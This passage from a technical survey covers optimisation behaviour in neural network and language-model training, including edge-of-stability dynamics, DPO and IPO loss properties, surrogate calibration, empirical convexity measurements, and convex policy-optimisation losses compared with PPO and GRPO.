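The logistic loss is convex in the margin, with curvature of at most 0.25. The Gauss–Newton term JᵀHJ multiplies this by the squared length of the Jacobian to give the curvature in the weights. Convexity in the margin does not limit the Jacobian, so the curvature in the weights can be large. If the squared length is 400, the largest curvature, known as the sharpness, is 0.25 × 400 = 100, ignoring the network's own curvature. Gradient descent is then unstable for step sizes above 2/100 = 0.02. On a parabola with this curvature, a step size of 0.021 makes the error grow a hundredfold in 49 steps.

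The curvature of the logistic loss falls away from its peak, so large steps can lead to a permanent cycle instead of divergence. This happens even in logistic regression, where the score is linear in the weights and the loss is convex in them. Take one weight w and two examples with the same input, 1, and opposite labels. The average loss is

½log(1 + e^(−w)) + ½log(1 + e^w)

For a pair of answers that annotators prefer equally often, the DPO loss as a function of the margin w is −½ log σ(w) − ½ log σ(−w). Its minimum is at w = 0, where the curvature is ¼, so the critical step size is 8. Suppose gradient descent starts at w = 1.776 with a step size of 10. The gradient σ(w) − ½ is 0.355, so the first step moves w to 1.776 − 3.55, or about −1.776, and the second step returns it to the start. This cycle repeats forever, and the loss stays at 1.04, although its minimum is 0.69.

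Classical theory guarantees that gradient descent converges for step sizes below 2/L, where L is the loss's largest curvature. The curvature λ at the minimum is often much smaller, and any step size below 2/λ gives convergence from a start close enough to the minimum. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient descent with such step sizes can fail to converge from other starts. With one weight, it converges from every start for step sizes up to 1/λ, but for every step size between 1/λ and 2/λ there is a dataset on which it can end in a cycle. With more weights, it can also cycle at step sizes below 1/λ.

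The starting weights can determine the outcome. Meng and colleagues ran the same step size from two starting points on a synthetic dataset with 12 examples and four features. The larger starting weights led to a cycle of two steps, and the smaller ones to a cycle of eight. Their theorems show that datasets that prevent convergence exist, without implying that they are common. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) points out that the constructions use very large examples that act as outliers.

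### The edge of stability

In logistic regression, the data determine L before training begins, but in a network the Jacobian changes during training, and so does the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training networks by gradient descent on the full training set. It tended to rise to 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stay at or just above that value. They named the rise progressive sharpening and the later phase the edge of stability. In an image classifier trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

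Gradient descent would diverge on a parabola with this much curvature, and at first the network behaved similarly. The weights oscillated more and more widely along the sharpest direction until the loss spiked. But the loss then resumed its decline, with frequent short-term rises. In one experiment, avoiding the oscillations by using a step size small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η took 3,700 iterations, compared with 1,000 at a larger step size.

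With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually fell near the end of training because the loss flattens as margins grow. The largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ kept rising, so the flattening came from the loss, not the network. This rise matters for guarantees such as the convergence rate of Logits Convex Optimization, which needs a fixed Jacobian and a step size set by its largest singular value. However, the networks in these experiments were trained from scratch, and fine-tuning may change the Jacobian less.

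Measuring sharpness directly takes too much computation for large language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, instead search along the optimiser's update for the smallest step that raises the loss. Their estimate is two divided by that step size, and computing it usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. They used this estimate to find progressive sharpening in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights.

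Adam rescales each weight's update, so the relevant sharpness is that of the rescaled problem. Kalra and colleagues derive its stability limit as

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of weight decay and β₁ controls how long the optimiser averages past gradients. At the common setting β₁ = 0.9, averaging makes the limit 19 times higher than without it.

Language models train at the edge of stability only some of the time. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested over 3,000 checkpoints from models with up to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation. The approximation always had some negative curvature, which makes training on it diverge at every learning rate, so they added enough positive curvature to cancel it. They then simulated training at a range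 of learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation diverged at learning rates just above the one actually used. This no longer happened when the batch size was small enough or after a large enough cut in the learning rate.

In some runs, the learning rate far exceeded the critical rate. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the critical rate averaged about a tenth of the actual rate. These runs did not diverge, but they finished with a higher loss than runs at more suitable rates.

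The optimiser also matters. At the step size where gradient descent reaches its stability limit on a parabola with a single weight, the loss stops falling and each step exactly reverses the one before. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies Muon, an optimiser that sets the singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to about one, using a version without momentum on language models with up to a billion weights. A suitably adapted measure of sharpness still levelled off, but the point where the loss stops falling came earlier, and updates did not exactly reverse. In some runs, raising the learning rate at a checkpoint increased the loss at first but lowered the final validation loss. A short-term rise in loss is therefore weak evidence that training is failing.

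The step sizes that work in practice are often larger than convergence proofs that require small steps allow. Those proofs therefore don't apply to training at the edge of stability, but this doesn't show that such training fails.

### Minimisers at infinity

Suppose a dataset contains one pair of answers and annotators always prefer the same one. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, without reaching a minimum. With β = 0.1, a margin of 10 is a log-ratio gap of 100, so the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one are e^100 (about 10^43) times those under the reference policy.

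The drift is slow because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. With a step size of 1, gradient descent directly on the margin takes about 150 steps to get from 0 to 5 and about 22,000 to reach 10. Logistic regression behaves the same way when a linear classifier can label every example correctly. The loss approaches its lowest possible value, but the weights don't converge. Meng and colleagues explain that the direction of the weights converges while their length grows without limit, at any step size.

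DPO is derived from a KL-penalised objective, but this does not prevent its margins from growing without bound. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference that never varies implies an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs the penalty at any β. If annotators instead choose the same answer 90% of the time, the optimal margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. At β = 0.1, this corresponds to a gap of about 22 between the two answers' log-probability ratios relative to the reference model. But when each pair has only one label, every pair looks unanimous in the data, even if other annotators would disagree. A network that can fit each label separately then keeps increasing all the margins, by an amount that depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

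IPO's squared loss does have a finite minimum. In terms of the log-ratio gap h, the loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ plays the role of β/2. With τ = 0.05, which corresponds to β = 0.1, the minimum is at h = 10, even if the preference is unanimous. If a fraction p of annotators prefer the first answer, the best gap is (2p − 1)/(2τ), which is 8 for p = 0.9. Both losses depend only on the gap, so the preferred answer's own probability can still fall.

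### Calibration

Gradient descent may reach a surrogate's finite minimum and still give the wrong answer. A surrogate is calibrated if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any prediction whose surrogate loss is within δ of the minimum has a true loss within ε of its minimum. This definition applies to one input at a time. Consistency is the corresponding property for a model's average loss under any data distribution. For ordinary binary classification, the hinge and logistic losses have both properties if the model can give any score to any input.

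A convex surrogate with too few outputs can fail to be calibrated. In *Trading off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode*, Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues (2024) represent each outcome as a corner of a shape and minimise the squared distance to the corner of the outcome that occurs. The best prediction is the average of the corners, weighted by their probabilities, and the nearest corner becomes the final answer. Suppose there are four outcomes, represented by the corners of a square. If two opposite corners each have probability ½, the average is the centre of the square, and it is the same if the other two corners each have probability ½ instead. Any fixed rule for breaking the tie must therefore choose an outcome of probability zero in one of the two cases, even though the loss is convex and minimised exactly.

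Nueve and colleagues prove that such cases exist whenever there are n outcomes and fewer than n − 1 outputs, but that the method gives the right answer when one outcome is likely enough. Their results concern this squared loss and do not apply directly to a softmax.

Convex surrogates fail more broadly when a classifier must resist manipulated inputs. Under the adversarial loss, a prediction is correct only if it stays correct for every input within a given distance of the original. For example, an input might have two equally likely labels, and a linear classifier's score might change by at most 0.5 within that distance. At a score of 0.8, small manipulations cannot change the predicted label, so the adversarial loss is ½. At a score of 0, they can change it in either direction, so the loss is 1. Yet the average logistic loss is higher at a score of 0.8 (0.77) than at 0 (0.69). Every convex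 function φ of the margin has a similar problem, since ½φ(z) + ½φ(−z) is never below φ(0).

*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) proves under general assumptions that convex surrogates are not calibrated for the adversarial loss when the model is a generalised linear model or a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Taking the worst value of a convex loss over all allowed manipulations, as is common in practice, does not make it calibrated. Some non-convex surrogates are calibrated, but no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions about the data. Assuming that the model class contains a minimiser of the surrogate restores consistency for some non-convex losses.

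A consistent surrogate may still have little practical value if its loss must be extremely small to guarantee a given true error. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2017) calculates how small it must be for structured outputs such as sequences. If the true loss counts any mistake as a complete failure, the required value for the paper's squared surrogate shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of possible outputs. For sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, k is about 10^94. A true loss that gives partial credit, combined with suitable restrictions on the scores, avoids this problem. The paper also notes that an inconsistent surrogate can sometimes reach an acceptable error exponentially faster than a consistent one.

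The LCO-MSE loss has a milder form of this weakness because it averages squared errors over the vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, an error of 1 in a single logit adds only 0.0000067 to the loss, even if that error changes which token is most likely.

### DPO as a misspecified estimator

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what happens when it cannot. DPO can only express rewards of the form β log(π/π_ref), where π is a policy that the network can represent. If the true reward is not among them, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO finds the expressible reward that minimizes the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The result therefore depends on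 which pairs the annotators compared.

Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0 and a policy with one weight, θ, which gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy is uniform, with θ = 0 and an expected reward of 1. The second response is the best, so θ should be negative. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. DPO represents the reward difference between these two as βθ. The true difference is 1, so minimising the loss gives θ ≈ 1/β. With β = 1, the three probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best response is now the least likely, and the expected reward has fallen to 0.85.

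None of the earlier failures plays a part in this example. Every margin is linear in θ, so the loss is convex in θ itself, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches its finite minimum. The calculation uses the exact preference probabilities, so a shortage of data isn't the cause either. With equal numbers of all three comparisons and β = 1, DPO would instead give θ ≈ −0.43 and raise the expected reward to 1.17. DPO moves θ in the wrong direction once comparisons between the first and third responses are about 3.7 times as common as each of the other two.

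Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with two-stage training, which uses a separate reward model. If the reward model is accurate, exactly optimising the KL-penalised objective cannot reduce the expected reward below that of the reference policy, whatever the policy class. In practice, the reward model may also be unable to represent the true reward, so two-stage training is not guaranteed to have this advantage.

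A language model has far more weights than this example, but also far more possible responses than weights. The theorem does not measure how much this limits the policies the model can express. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable variable for each response in the data to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. IPO, which lacks these extra variables, reached 31.7%, so a different loss can improve on DPO without correcting the misspecification.

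## Measurements of convexity during real training

A composed loss that is non-convex overall can still satisfy, along the training path, the inequalities that convergence proofs derive from convexity. Several groups have checked this on real networks by comparing the gradient with the direction to a known solution, measuring the curvature of the loss, or testing whether formulas from convex theory predict the loss curve.

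### The convexity gap and the convexity ratio

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, define two quantities to compute during training. The convexity gap compares the current weights θ_t with a reference point θ_ref:

gap = F(θ_t) − F(θ_ref) − ∇F(θ_t)·(θ_t − θ_ref)

Here F is the loss on the current batch of data. A convex function is never below its linear approximation at θ_t, so its gap is never positive. For example, the gap for the parabola ½θ² is −½(θ_t − θ_ref)². A positive gap therefore proves that the loss is not convex, but the loss can also be non-convex when the gap is negative, because the gap compares only two points.

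The gap measures convexity over a single step when the reference is the previous step's weights. Tran and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and pre-trained the language models BERT and GPT-2. They used both AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The average gap was consistently negative for CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, often changed sign for BERT, and was always positive for ImageNet.

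Convergence proofs need more than convex-looking steps, because they compare the current weights with a solution that may be far away. The convexity ratio tests this longer-range property:

K = Σ_t ∇F(θ_t)·(θ_t − θ_ref) / Σ_t (F(θ_t) − F(θ_ref))

Here F is the loss over the whole dataset, and θ_ref is the final point of an earlier training run. Tran and colleagues estimate F from a large batch where necessary. If F is convex, K is at least 1.

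The ratio matters because of how the standard proof works. Adding up the changes in squared distance to θ_ref over T steps of gradient descent with step size η gives

2η Σ_t ∇F(θ_t)·(θ_t − θ_ref) = ‖θ_0 − θ_ref‖² − ‖θ_T − θ_ref‖² + η² Σ_t ‖∇F(θ_t)‖²

For any differentiable loss, if the starting distance to θ_ref is D and no gradient is longer than G, the average of ∇F(θ_t)·(θ_t − θ_ref) is at most D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2, which equals DG/√T at the best step size. Dividing by K gives a bound on the average excess loss. The proof therefore works for any fixed positive K, although a small K weakens the bound.

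On CIFAR-10, the ratio was consistent with convexity under AdamW and stayed above 0.5 under SGD with momentum. For BERT, it was between 0.1 and 1. A ratio of 0.1 makes the bound ten times weaker, so the same guarantee would take a hundred times as many steps. For GPT-2 and ImageNet, the ratio was negative, so the proof gives no guarantee.

### What a negative ratio means

For plain gradient descent, the sum on the left of the identity above, and therefore the ratio, can be negative only if θ_T is farther than θ_0 from θ_ref, the earlier run's solution. The identity is not exact for momentum or AdamW, so it is only a guide to the measured runs.

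Training can succeed while moving away from one solution if it approaches another. Suppose gradient descent on the two-weight network moves in small steps from (0.8, 0.8) towards the solution at (1, 1). The loss is convex along this segment, so every step has a negative gap. The ratio for the first step is about 1.8 relative to (1, 1) but −16 relative to the other solution, (−1, −1). The GPT-2 result, with convex-looking steps and a negative ratio, could arise in the same way. A large network has many equivalent solutions, since reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the outputs.

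Using the run's own endpoint as the reference creates the opposite problem. If θ_ref = θ_T, the term ‖θ_T − θ_ref‖² is zero, so the right-hand side of the identity is positive no matter how non-convex the loss is. The ratio is therefore always positive for plain gradient descent, and only its size is informative.

Riabinin, Khaled and Richtárik (2025), in *A Novel Unified Parametric Assumption for Nonconvex Optimization*, use the run's own endpoint to test a relaxed inequality:

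∇F(θ_t)·(θ_t − θ_T) ≥ F(θ_t) − F(θ_T) − c

The slack c allows for some non-convexity. For a three-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, a slack of at most 0.402 was enough, and the average slack stayed close to zero. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 also needed little slack. Convergence depends on the average slack, because the theorem's error bound includes a term at least twice that average, which longer training does not remove. These results are encouraging, but some of the agreement with convexity follows automatically from the choice of endpoint.

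Tran and colleagues also tested a condition required by the usual proof for smooth non-convex losses, that each step has a negative inner product, on average, with the gradient at the point where the step ends. In almost all their deep-learning runs the inner product was positive, so going any further in the same direction would have raised the loss. This is not evidence against convexity, because the same thing happens on a parabola with curvature L at every step size above 1/L, although gradient descent converges for step sizes up to 2/L. The positive inner products are consistent with an optimiser bouncing between the walls of a narrow valley, as at the edge of stability.

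### Curvature along the path

The eigenvalues of the Hessian give a more local test, since a loss that is convex around a point has no negative eigenvalues there. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) summarises earlier measurements of these eigenvalues. Many are large and negative at the start of training, but they quickly move towards zero and become much smaller in magnitude than the positive ones.

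For output-convex losses, negative curvature may shrink during training because the network-curvature term depends on the loss gradient at the outputs, which tends to shrink as the predictions improve.

Negative curvature rarely disappears during training. Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), reports experiments first published in 2022 on small image classifiers and one regression task. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was negative almost throughout training, though small in magnitude compared with the largest. Yunis also computed pairs of possible next updates from different batches and found that the loss on the line between them was almost always convex, from the beginning of training to the end. In language models, Cai, Huang and colleagues also found some negative curvature at the checkpoints they tested.

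Negative curvature can matter over a long run even when it is much smaller than the largest positive curvature. At the edge of stability, the largest eigenvalue is about 2/η. An eigenvalue of −0.002/η is a thousand times smaller in magnitude, but it makes any displacement in its direction grow by 0.2% per step. If the direction stays the same, the displacement doubles about every 350 steps.

Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, compare gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps. Their bound on the distance between the two grows exponentially with the negative curvature accumulated along the path. They also prove that, for networks with ReLU-like activations and starting weights near zero, the smallest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian is far less negative along the path of gradient flow than at arbitrary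 points. They call such paths "roughly convex", although some negative curvature can remain.

Yunis also tested convexity over longer distances. After training a network for a while, he made several copies and continued training each one on the data in a different order. He then took random weighted averages of the copies' final weights. If he had made the copies after an early phase of training, these averages almost always had a lower training loss than the nearest copy. The distances between the copies were of the same order as the distance each had travelled, so the copies had not just stayed close together.

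The loss therefore looks convex across a large region around the final weights. But copies that separated too early ended in different regions, which supports the view that a negative convexity ratio can come from comparing two different solutions. Neither of Yunis's local measures changed noticeably at the point in training after which separated copies ended in the same region. So steps that look convex are poor evidence of convexity over the distances that matter for convergence proofs.

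### Convex theory and learning-rate schedules

Other researchers calculate how the loss would fall if it were convex and compare the result with real training. They use a bound that Defazio and colleagues proved for SGD in 2023, which applies to the loss at the last step and not just to the average over the run. If the learning rate decays linearly from a peak η to zero, the bound for a long run is approximately

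F(θ_T) − F* ≤ D²/(ηT) + ηG²

where F* is the minimum loss, D is the distance from the starting weights to a minimiser and G bounds the size of the gradients. A higher learning rate reduces the first term, because training covers the distance faster, but increases the second. The best peak rate is D/(G√T), so a run four times as long should use half the rate. The bound is then 2DG/√T.

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, set D and G to 1 and computed the full bound at every step for two common schedules. The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training. The warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant and then reduces it to zero in a final cooldown. The curves closely resembled the validation loss of a language model with 210 million weights, including a sudden drop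 during the cooldown. A bound on the best loss so far, which is more common in convex theory, did not resemble the validation loss in this way.

The bound also predicts that the best peak learning rate for a linear decay over the whole run is roughly twice the best rate for a cooldown over the last 20% of training. Schaipp and colleagues confirmed this almost exactly on a model with 124 million weights. In another test, they extended training from 50,000 to 100,000 steps and multiplied the learning rate by 0.525, the factor calculated from the bound. The final loss was about 0.01 lower than with the rate unchanged, an improvement that would otherwise have taken about 6% more training.

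Schaipp and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers SGD on convex losses, while they trained their language models with AdamW on non-convex ones. They also acknowledge that they cannot explain the match. The drop during cooldown, however, does not require convexity over long distances. On a parabola, SGD with a small step size η and gradient noise of variance s² settles at an average loss of about ηs²/4 instead of zero, so lowering η lowers the loss. The two-weight network behaves the same way across the valley around (1, 1), although its loss is non-convex elsewhere.

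### Fitted bounds

Bu, Xu and Mao went further and treated D, G and F* as unknown constants to estimate from the loss curve. They fitted the bound to half of a run's steps and used it to predict the loss for the rest. The predictions explained at least 95% of the variation in the loss (R² ≥ 0.95) for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and for GPT-2, with several optimisers and schedules.

They also predicted how the final loss depends on the length of training. If the peak learning rate is proportional to 1/√T, the fitted form is

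L(T) ≈ L_∞ + Q/√T

where L_∞ is the loss that an infinitely long run would approach and Q depends on the model and learning rate. For a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, the formula worked for runs of more than about 2,500 steps and extrapolated to runs about 80 times as long. The learning rate tuned on that model also carried over to one with 7 billion weights, 70 times as large, whose losses followed the same form.

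Bu, Xu and Mao state that they "renounce the physical meaning" of the fitted constants D and G, partly because the theorem does not cover optimisers such as AdamW even when the loss is convex. They choose D to make the curve match the data, so it can no longer be checked by measuring the distance to a minimiser, as it could in the theory.

In their analysis of Chinchilla, a family of language models, all the fits had an R² of at least 0.978. Yet the estimated limiting loss L_∞ was 2.016 for a model with 3 billion weights and 2.053 for one with 12.6 billion, although a larger model should be able to reach a lower loss. The fit for the larger model used only three runs to estimate two constants.

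The 1/√T rule for the learning rate is also less settled than these fits suggest. Bu, Xu and Mao list earlier studies in which the best peak rate was proportional to T^(−α), with α between 0.125 and 0.70. For a run 100 times as long, those exponents would divide the rate by between 1.8 and 25, while the convex rule would divide it by 10.

A follow-up paper, *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, November 2026), combines the convex formula with ordinary scaling laws, which predict the final loss from the amount of computation. It excludes an initial burn-in period because the loss follows the convex formula only after some training. Cutkosky, who helped measure the negative convexity ratios, is a co-author, as is Defazio.

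The follow-up's largest test was a forecast for a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion weights. The researchers fitted the shape of the loss curve to much smaller models and to the first 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints. They took the level of the final loss from Microsoft's own scaling law. The forecast was within 0.68% of the actual loss at every remaining checkpoint.

Curves for accuracy on a multiple-choice test and for the overall size of the weights also coincided across models of different sizes after suitable rescaling. Training does not minimise either quantity, and the convex bound does not describe them, so regular, predictable curves are not in themselves a sign of convexity.

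### Whether the findings conflict

Both sets of experiments include ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with AdamW among the optimisers. Tran and colleagues found a negative convexity ratio, while Bu, Xu and Mao predicted the loss with an R² of at least 0.95. These results are compatible because the inequality behind the ratio is sufficient but not necessary for the bound, so a loss can violate the inequality and still follow a curve of the predicted shape.

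The ratio depends on the direction of the gradient relative to a particular solution, whereas a loss curve contains only the loss values along the training path. Changing the loss function away from that path could make it non-convex without altering the curve. Bu, Xu and Mao conclude that deep learning "quickly becomes weakly convex" after a short period of training. Their fits support the narrower conclusion that a formula derived from convex theory describes the loss curve well.

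They note that the proof requires only the right inequalities between the weights along the path and a minimiser, not convexity everywhere. The convexity ratio comes close to testing this condition, but the fits do not test it. The negative ratios are also inconclusive, because they include the first steps of training, when the excess loss is largest, and use a single reference point. A better test would calculate the ratio after the burn-in period, using the endpoints of several runs that separated at different times as reference points.

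### Reinforcement learning and preference training

All these experiments used supervised tasks: classification, regression, and predicting text or images. The experiment closest to training a policy from rewards or preferences is by Bu, Xu and Mao, who fine-tuned a vision-language model with about a billion weights on example answers. The final loss followed the 1/√T formula for runs of more than about 2,000 steps. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* reports how far PPO moves a model's weights, but that distance is not a measure of convexity.

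The same tests would be easy to run on DPO, because its loss is fixed. PPO's surrogate changes, so the gap and ratio would have to be measured either within a single inner loop or on an estimate of the expected reward. The results for supervised training may not carry over to PPO, because its loss is not convex in the network's outputs, so the Gauss–Newton term can add negative curvature of its own.

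These experiments also do not establish that output-convexity makes training behave well, since nearly all of them used output-convex losses. Output-convexity does not guarantee a positive convexity ratio, because ResNet-18 had one on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet with the same type of loss. Testing whether output-convexity helps would require changing the loss while keeping the network and data the same.

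An experiment by Riabinin and colleagues is a small exception. It used a linear classifier with a sigmoid loss, which is not convex in the classifier's score. The relaxed inequality held with a slack of at most 0.221, compared with 0.402 for the network trained on Fashion-MNIST. But the sigmoid loss is always between 0 and 1, so 0.221 is a substantial fraction of its range, and a linear classifier has no network curvature.

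## Experiments that change the loss in reinforcement learning

If output-convexity makes training stable, replacing a non-convex loss with a convex one should improve stability even when the network, data and rewards stay the same. Several groups have replaced PPO's loss and reported steadier training. Most also changed other things, and some of their replacement losses are not convex in the logits either.

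### Logits Convex Optimization against PPO

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* tests LCO on four language models with 3 to 4 billion weights. LCO fits the policy to a target with a loss that is convex in the logits. Each model was first trained on 1,000 example answers. A larger model from the same family, trained with DPO, then supplied the rewards.

The competing algorithms were REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method), PPO and three methods that need no value network. One of these, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. DAPO and GSPO are variants of GRPO designed to be more stable. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, averaged over four random seeds.

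| Method | Loss in the logits | Qwen-2.5-3B (%) | Qwen-3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Not convex | 55.4 ± 1.0 | 67.8 ± 0.8 |
| GRPO | Not convex | 57.8 ± 0.3 | 67.6 ± 1.2 |
| GSPO | Not convex | 56.8 ± 1.4 | 66.4 ± 1.6 |
| LCO-MSE | Strongly convex | 59.2 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 1.4 |
| LCO-LCH | Strongly convex in any bounded region | 61.4 ± 2.0 | 69.4 ± 2.0 |
| LCO-KLD | Convex | 60.8 ± 0.5 | 73.2 ± 1.3 |
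| DPO-trained reward model | – | 58.3 ± 1.8 | 69.2 ± 2.3 |

Results on other tasks mostly favoured LCO too. In a reading-comprehension test scored by three reward models, LCO-KLD averaged 0.607 with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.525 for the best competing algorithm. On AlpacaEval 2, LCO-KLD had a length-controlled win rate of 32.9% with Qwen-3-4B, compared with 27.2% for PPO. But with Mistral-3-3B, GRPO did slightly better than every version of LCO.

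PPO and LCO-KLD differ more clearly in their training logs. In the PPO run, gradients began to oscillate after about 6,000 steps, and the probabilities of sampled tokens also fell sharply. LCO-KLD's gradient norm, entropy and token probabilities stayed steady throughout, and its accuracy kept rising until it overtook PPO's. The paper traces PPO's large gradients mainly to samples with negative advantages. It compares the logs of only PPO and LCO-KLD, so the comparison does not show whether GRPO was unstable or LCO-MSE was steady.

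### Whether convexity explains the gains

All three versions of LCO are convex in the logits and take their targets from the same formula, yet their results differ widely. Only LCO-MSE is strongly convex everywhere. On Qwen-3-4B it scored 67.2%, slightly below PPO and six points below LCO-KLD, though on Qwen-2.5-3B it beat PPO by 3.8 points. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* attributes LCO-MSE's weaker results to its sensitivity to noise in the advantages.

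With 150,000 tokens, LCO-MSE's curvature is only 0.000013 in every direction, so its strong convexity matters little. LCO-KLD's curvature can reach 0.5 in directions that shift probability between likely tokens. The scores therefore do not rule out that convexity helps, but they show that a convex loss with a fixed target is not always enough to beat PPO.

The paper also attributes differences in speed to convexity. LCO-KLD matched PPO's accuracy on Qwen-2.5-3B with about half the training samples, and LCO-LCH needed only about a third as many as LCO-KLD, which the paper explains by LCO-LCH being more strongly convex. The speed comparison left out LCO-MSE, which would have been the natural check on this explanation.

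The main experiments also gave LCO more information than its competitors. LCO's default advantages cover every token in the vocabulary, whereas PPO and GRPO learn only from the token they sampled. Two distillation methods, which train the policy to imitate the larger DPO-trained model, provide a partial control. On Qwen-3-4B, MiniLLM scored 66.3% and GKD scored 67.7%, both close to PPO, so access to the larger model's predictions is not enough to produce LCO-KLD's 73.2%. But the distillation methods also had a different target from LCO, which was the larger model rather than an adjusted version of the old policy.

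A fairer test restricts LCO to the advantage of the sampled token and sets all other advantages to zero. The paper reports this test on two smaller models, with a program that gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. LCO-KLD scored 46.2 ± 2.5% on MATH500 with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 44.7 ± 1.4% for GRPO. With Qwen-3-1.7B, the scores were 61.4 ± 1.3% and 56.2 ± 1.3%.

The paper's text calls the ± figures standard deviations, but its table captions call them standard errors. The lead on Qwen-2.5-1.5B is about one standard error of the difference if the figures are standard deviations over four seeds, and about half that if they are standard errors. The lead on Qwen-3-1.7B is at least 2.8 standard errors either way. When the DPO-trained model supplied the rewards for sampled tokens, LCO-KLD beat PPO by about eight points on both models.

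LCO therefore still outperforms the competing methods without the extra information, at least on one of the two models when a program checks the answers. The methods also differ in other ways. Setting the advantages of unsampled tokens to zero makes their target logits equal to the old ones, so LCO resists changes to these tokens in a way that PPO does not. The competing methods used settings from their original papers or from a standard software library, and might have done better with separate tuning. Besides a lack of convexity, the paper lists noisy advantages, the variance of the probability ratio and the mismatch between old and new policies as causes of instability.

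### Limits on how far the policy moves

LCO's stability could come from bounded gradients, a fixed target, less noise or a tighter limit on policy change. None of these requires a loss that is convex in the logits. Experiments with other algorithms provide some evidence on each.

The clearest evidence on policy change comes from Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* For each sampled token, GRPO's gradient is

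(1 or 0, depending on the clip) × A × ρ × ∇log π

The clip limits how far the policy can move, and the ratio ρ corrects for using data from the old policy. Zhang and colleagues removed each in turn while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They took two gradient steps per batch. Removing ρ barely affected stability, but removing the clip made training unstable within 300 steps.

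Removing ρ also changes the shape of the loss. Inside the clip range, −Aρ becomes −A log π, which is convex in the logits for positive advantages and concave for negative ones. This change made little difference, which is some evidence against convexity as the main factor. The evidence is weak because each batch is used for only two steps, so the ratios stay close to 1 and both losses have nearly the same gradients.

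With one step per batch, the ratio is always 1, so clipping has no effect. In this setting, GRPO improved at first but collapsed within 800 steps, even with a small KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues prevented the collapse with likelihood-gated policy optimization (LGPO), which ignores any response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86. They filter these responses because a small change in a token's probability p requires a KL divergence proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), which is about 25 times larger at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

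LGPO stayed stable for all 800 steps, although its loss contains concave terms for responses with negative advantages. Stable training therefore does not require a loss that is convex in the logits. In separate training on mathematics, LGPO scored 65.2% on MATH500 and GRPO 64.4%, so the gate did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by their standard deviation, remained stable for 300 steps without a clip, which shows that an explicit limit on policy change is not always necessary. Zhang and colleagues attribute this stability to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates.

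### Clipping-Free Policy Optimization

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the clip with a quadratic penalty taken from an earlier method called Simple Policy Optimization (SPO). The loss for each token becomes

−ρA + (|A|/(2ε))(ρ − 1)²

With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the objective's gradient with respect to ρ shrinks steadily from full strength at ρ = 1 to zero at ρ = 1.2, and beyond that point it pulls the policy back. PPO's gradient instead drops abruptly to zero at ρ = 1.2.

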